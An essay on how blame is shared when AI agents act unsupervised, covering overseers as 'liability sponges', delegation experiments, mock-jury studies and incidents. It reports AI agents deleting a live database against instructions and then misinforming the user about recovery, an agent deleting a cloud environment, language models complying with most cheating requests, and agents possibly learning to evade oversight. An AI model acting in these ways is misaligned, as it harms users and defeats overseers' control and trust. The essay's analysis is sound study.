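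One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early explanations stressed the operators' mistakes, though a presidential commission also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. The "Succeeded" status of a scheduled task could mislead a clerk in the same way.

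In her analysis of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Melanie Fink raises a related worry that a legally required overseer could become a "liability sponge", held responsible for a system they can't really control. Suppose a recruitment agent prepares 400 rejections overnight and the overseer has 20 minutes to approve them in the morning, or three seconds per applicant. If an applicant later complains, the company can produce the overseer's approval as evidence of human oversight.

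The Act's duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, so the Act itself does not put the overseer in this position. She could use it in her defence if her employer hadn't given her the training, authority and support it requires. But this may not help her much in a disciplinary meeting or in public, where people may know only that she approved the decision. Baum and colleagues cite research by Faas and others showing how a human approval step can lend legitimacy to decisions the person didn't really control.

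A similar problem could arise with the named owners that the draft on financial firms recommends. If an owner can't stop the agent or change its permissions, naming them mainly lets the company decide in advance whom to blame.

### What control makes blame fair

Baum and colleagues draw on the account of meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons changed. At least one person must also understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to take responsibility for it. An agent could match every price and still fail the first condition if it ignored the wholesaler's wish to keep small suppliers in business.

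For an individual supervisor, fair blame would require at least:

- the authority to limit the agent's permissions, stop it, or refuse to use it
- information about its known faults, and about its actions in time to respond
- enough time and skill to use that information
- a precaution that a reasonable person in her position would have taken and that would probably have prevented the harm

The time requirement is easy to check. Reading the example agent's 3,840 weekend actions at ten seconds each would take almost 11 hours. If the clerk's employer gives her one hour on Monday, she can read about 9 percent of them, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing an error among the rest.

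Blame also depends on how other people would have done in the supervisor's place. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 percent of professional testers approved a dangerous command, so a supervisor who makes the same mistake may not have been unusually careless. However, people may take more care outside a test.

These conditions shouldn't excuse supervisors too easily. A supervisor who ignores a clear alert, or gives an agent permissions she knows are too broad, has control and deserves some blame. But a supervisor may have less control than she appears to. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could lead agents to evade oversight.

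### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegation may also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Reporting the true rolls earned 35 cents in total, and always reporting a six earned 25 cents more.

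In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a simple program. The groups that delegated gave their instructions in different ways:

| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
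| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Results were very similar in a second study of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of spelling out a lie. People have to do that when they tell a program to report a two as a six, but they can avoid it by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the method to the program.

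The 15 percent figure may exaggerate how many people set out to cheat, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who chose at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of these categories, which suggests that the dial's format doesn't explain the whole effect.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two kinds of agent. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people on average wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 percent) than they wanted human agents to declare (85.0 percent).

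Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. People carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out roughly 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die task. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so these rates may not apply to current agents. But the comparison shows that a company that replaces a person with an AI agent could lose someone who might refuse a dishonest request.

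Overnight instructions often set a goal, as the dial did. An example is "get overdue payments down by Monday", whereas "send each customer one reminder after 30 days" specifies the action. The experiments suggest that setting a goal makes it easier to ask for misconduct without saying so. They involved a few cents and no working relationships, so they can't show how often this happens in offices.

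*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Incentives may explain the difference from the die task, because cheating in that task benefits only the cheater, whereas everyone in the group gains from avoiding the loss. People also delegate to other humans to avoid uncomfortable choices. The same paper cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who delegated to other humans chose those who would donate the least.

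### How observers divide blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. The versions differed in who had chosen the goal and the method. Just over 50 people read each version and rated the user's and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

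| Who made the choices | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed further when the AI also chose the goal. Participants may have thought the user deserved some blame just for using such a system. The ratings in each row add up to more than 100, so these participants did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided either.

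In another version, the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants then saw the person as the greater cause, even when each had done what the other did in the original story. When the story included the developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their rating of the user but not of the AI. These two results concern causation, which is related to blame but different, since someone can cause an accident without being at fault.

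Other studies conflict on whether people blame humans or machines more. Carro and Lagnado cite research on self-driving cars in which people blamed humans less than the automated systems. In a healthcare study by Qiao and colleagues, people judged humans and AI roughly similarly. In an agricultural example by Stuart and Kneer, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. The results seem to depend on the setting and on how independent people think the machine is, so none of them gives a general rate at which blame moves from people to AI.

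Juries may divide blame differently, because they have to apply legal rules. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) set up a more detailed test in which mock jurors considered whether the victim, deployer and user had contributed to a harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it, or could have prevented it with reasonable effort. Separating the last two questions is useful for night work, because a clerk may have a duty to supervise an agent but be unable to stop a particular action while she sleeps.

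The study also concerns "liability cliffs", where a small change in fault makes a large difference to compensation. In many US states, a victim who is 50 percent to blame for a $10,000 loss can recover $5,000, but one who is 51 percent to blame gets nothing. A small shift in blame from an AI system to the victim could therefore determine whether the victim gets any compensation.

### What delegators feel

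How strongly others blame a person is a poor guide to how responsible she feels. She may feel guilty about an agent's mistake that everyone else excuses, or she may feel nothing, even when others blame her, because she never saw the mistake happen.

Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions after delegating, but found no clear pattern. Their main results could mean that people feel less responsible when they give vague instructions, or that they feel just as responsible but cheat more because they expect others to blame them less.

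In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), Kirchkamp and Strobel had people divide money jointly with either another person or a computer. The type of partner had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on how they divided the money. But these people still took part in the decision, whereas someone who leaves an agent running overnight hands it over completely.

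Some delegators do feel responsible. Summer Yue, for example, called the loss of her emails a "rookie mistake". But she was watching as her agent deleted them, and the emails were her own. Someone who reads the next morning that their agent caused a supplier a loss might react differently. None of these experiments tested people whose agents had worked while they slept, so it is still unclear whether always-on delegation reduces felt responsibility.

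### Blame after real failures

Companies have explained failures of automated systems in very different ways.

| Incident | Who took the blame | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database (July 2025) | Replit's chief executive accepted that its product had failed | Replit separated test databases from live ones and added a planning-only mode |
| An Amazon cloud service failed after engineers used the company's coding agent (December 2025) | Amazon blamed user error | Amazon required a second person's review for access to live systems and added training |
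| An Uber test car killed a pedestrian (March 2018) | Prosecutors charged the safety operator | Uber put a second person back in its test cars |

The Replit customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses. He said that the agent had ignored his instruction to make no further changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit changed the product so that users would depend less on the agent following instructions, although it could have blamed Lemkin for giving an experimental agent access to important data.

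The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate a computing environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputed this explanation, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change.

Both accounts may be true, since the agent could have chosen a destructive action that only the excess permissions made possible. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize the user's mistake. The review requirement suggests the company also saw a weakness in its own controls.

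The Uber case involved a car rather than an office agent, but it shows how much blame can fall on the person supervising a machine. US safety investigators found that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its failure to guard against operator complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road and braked, but Uber had chosen to put her alone in a job that people do badly over long periods, so it is hard to see why she alone should face criminal punishment.

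### Who bears the cost of checking

In ordinary work, people can pass responsibility to others even when nothing goes badly wrong. Rahman and colleagues, in their October 2026 study of code reviewers, use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer inherits when a change looks finished but its author hasn't properly explained it, tested it or agreed to maintain it.

Of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 43 percent described frustration or strain from this kind of work. One felt that authors were treating the reviewer as "a human debugger". About 61 percent stressed that someone must understand and stand behind the change.

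Reviewers also wanted more explanation for AI-written code. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52 percent would probably accept a human-written version without more explanation if it passed its automatic tests. Only 20 percent would do the same for an AI-written version. Rahman and colleagues treat this gap as an upper bound on the effect of AI authorship, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and always came in the same order.

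These are reviewers' accounts, so they don't show whether authors felt less responsible. An author may care about the code but not realise how much work it creates for reviewers. If an agent saves the author ten minutes but takes up an hour of the reviewer's time, as one respondent imagined, the author's own records would show only the ten minutes saved.

Rahman and colleagues suggest attaching to each change a record of what the AI generated, what a person revised, which tests that person ran and who will maintain the code. After a failure, the record would help show who had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame. Preparing it would take some of the time the author saved by using an agent, but the reviewer would not have to reconstruct the same information.
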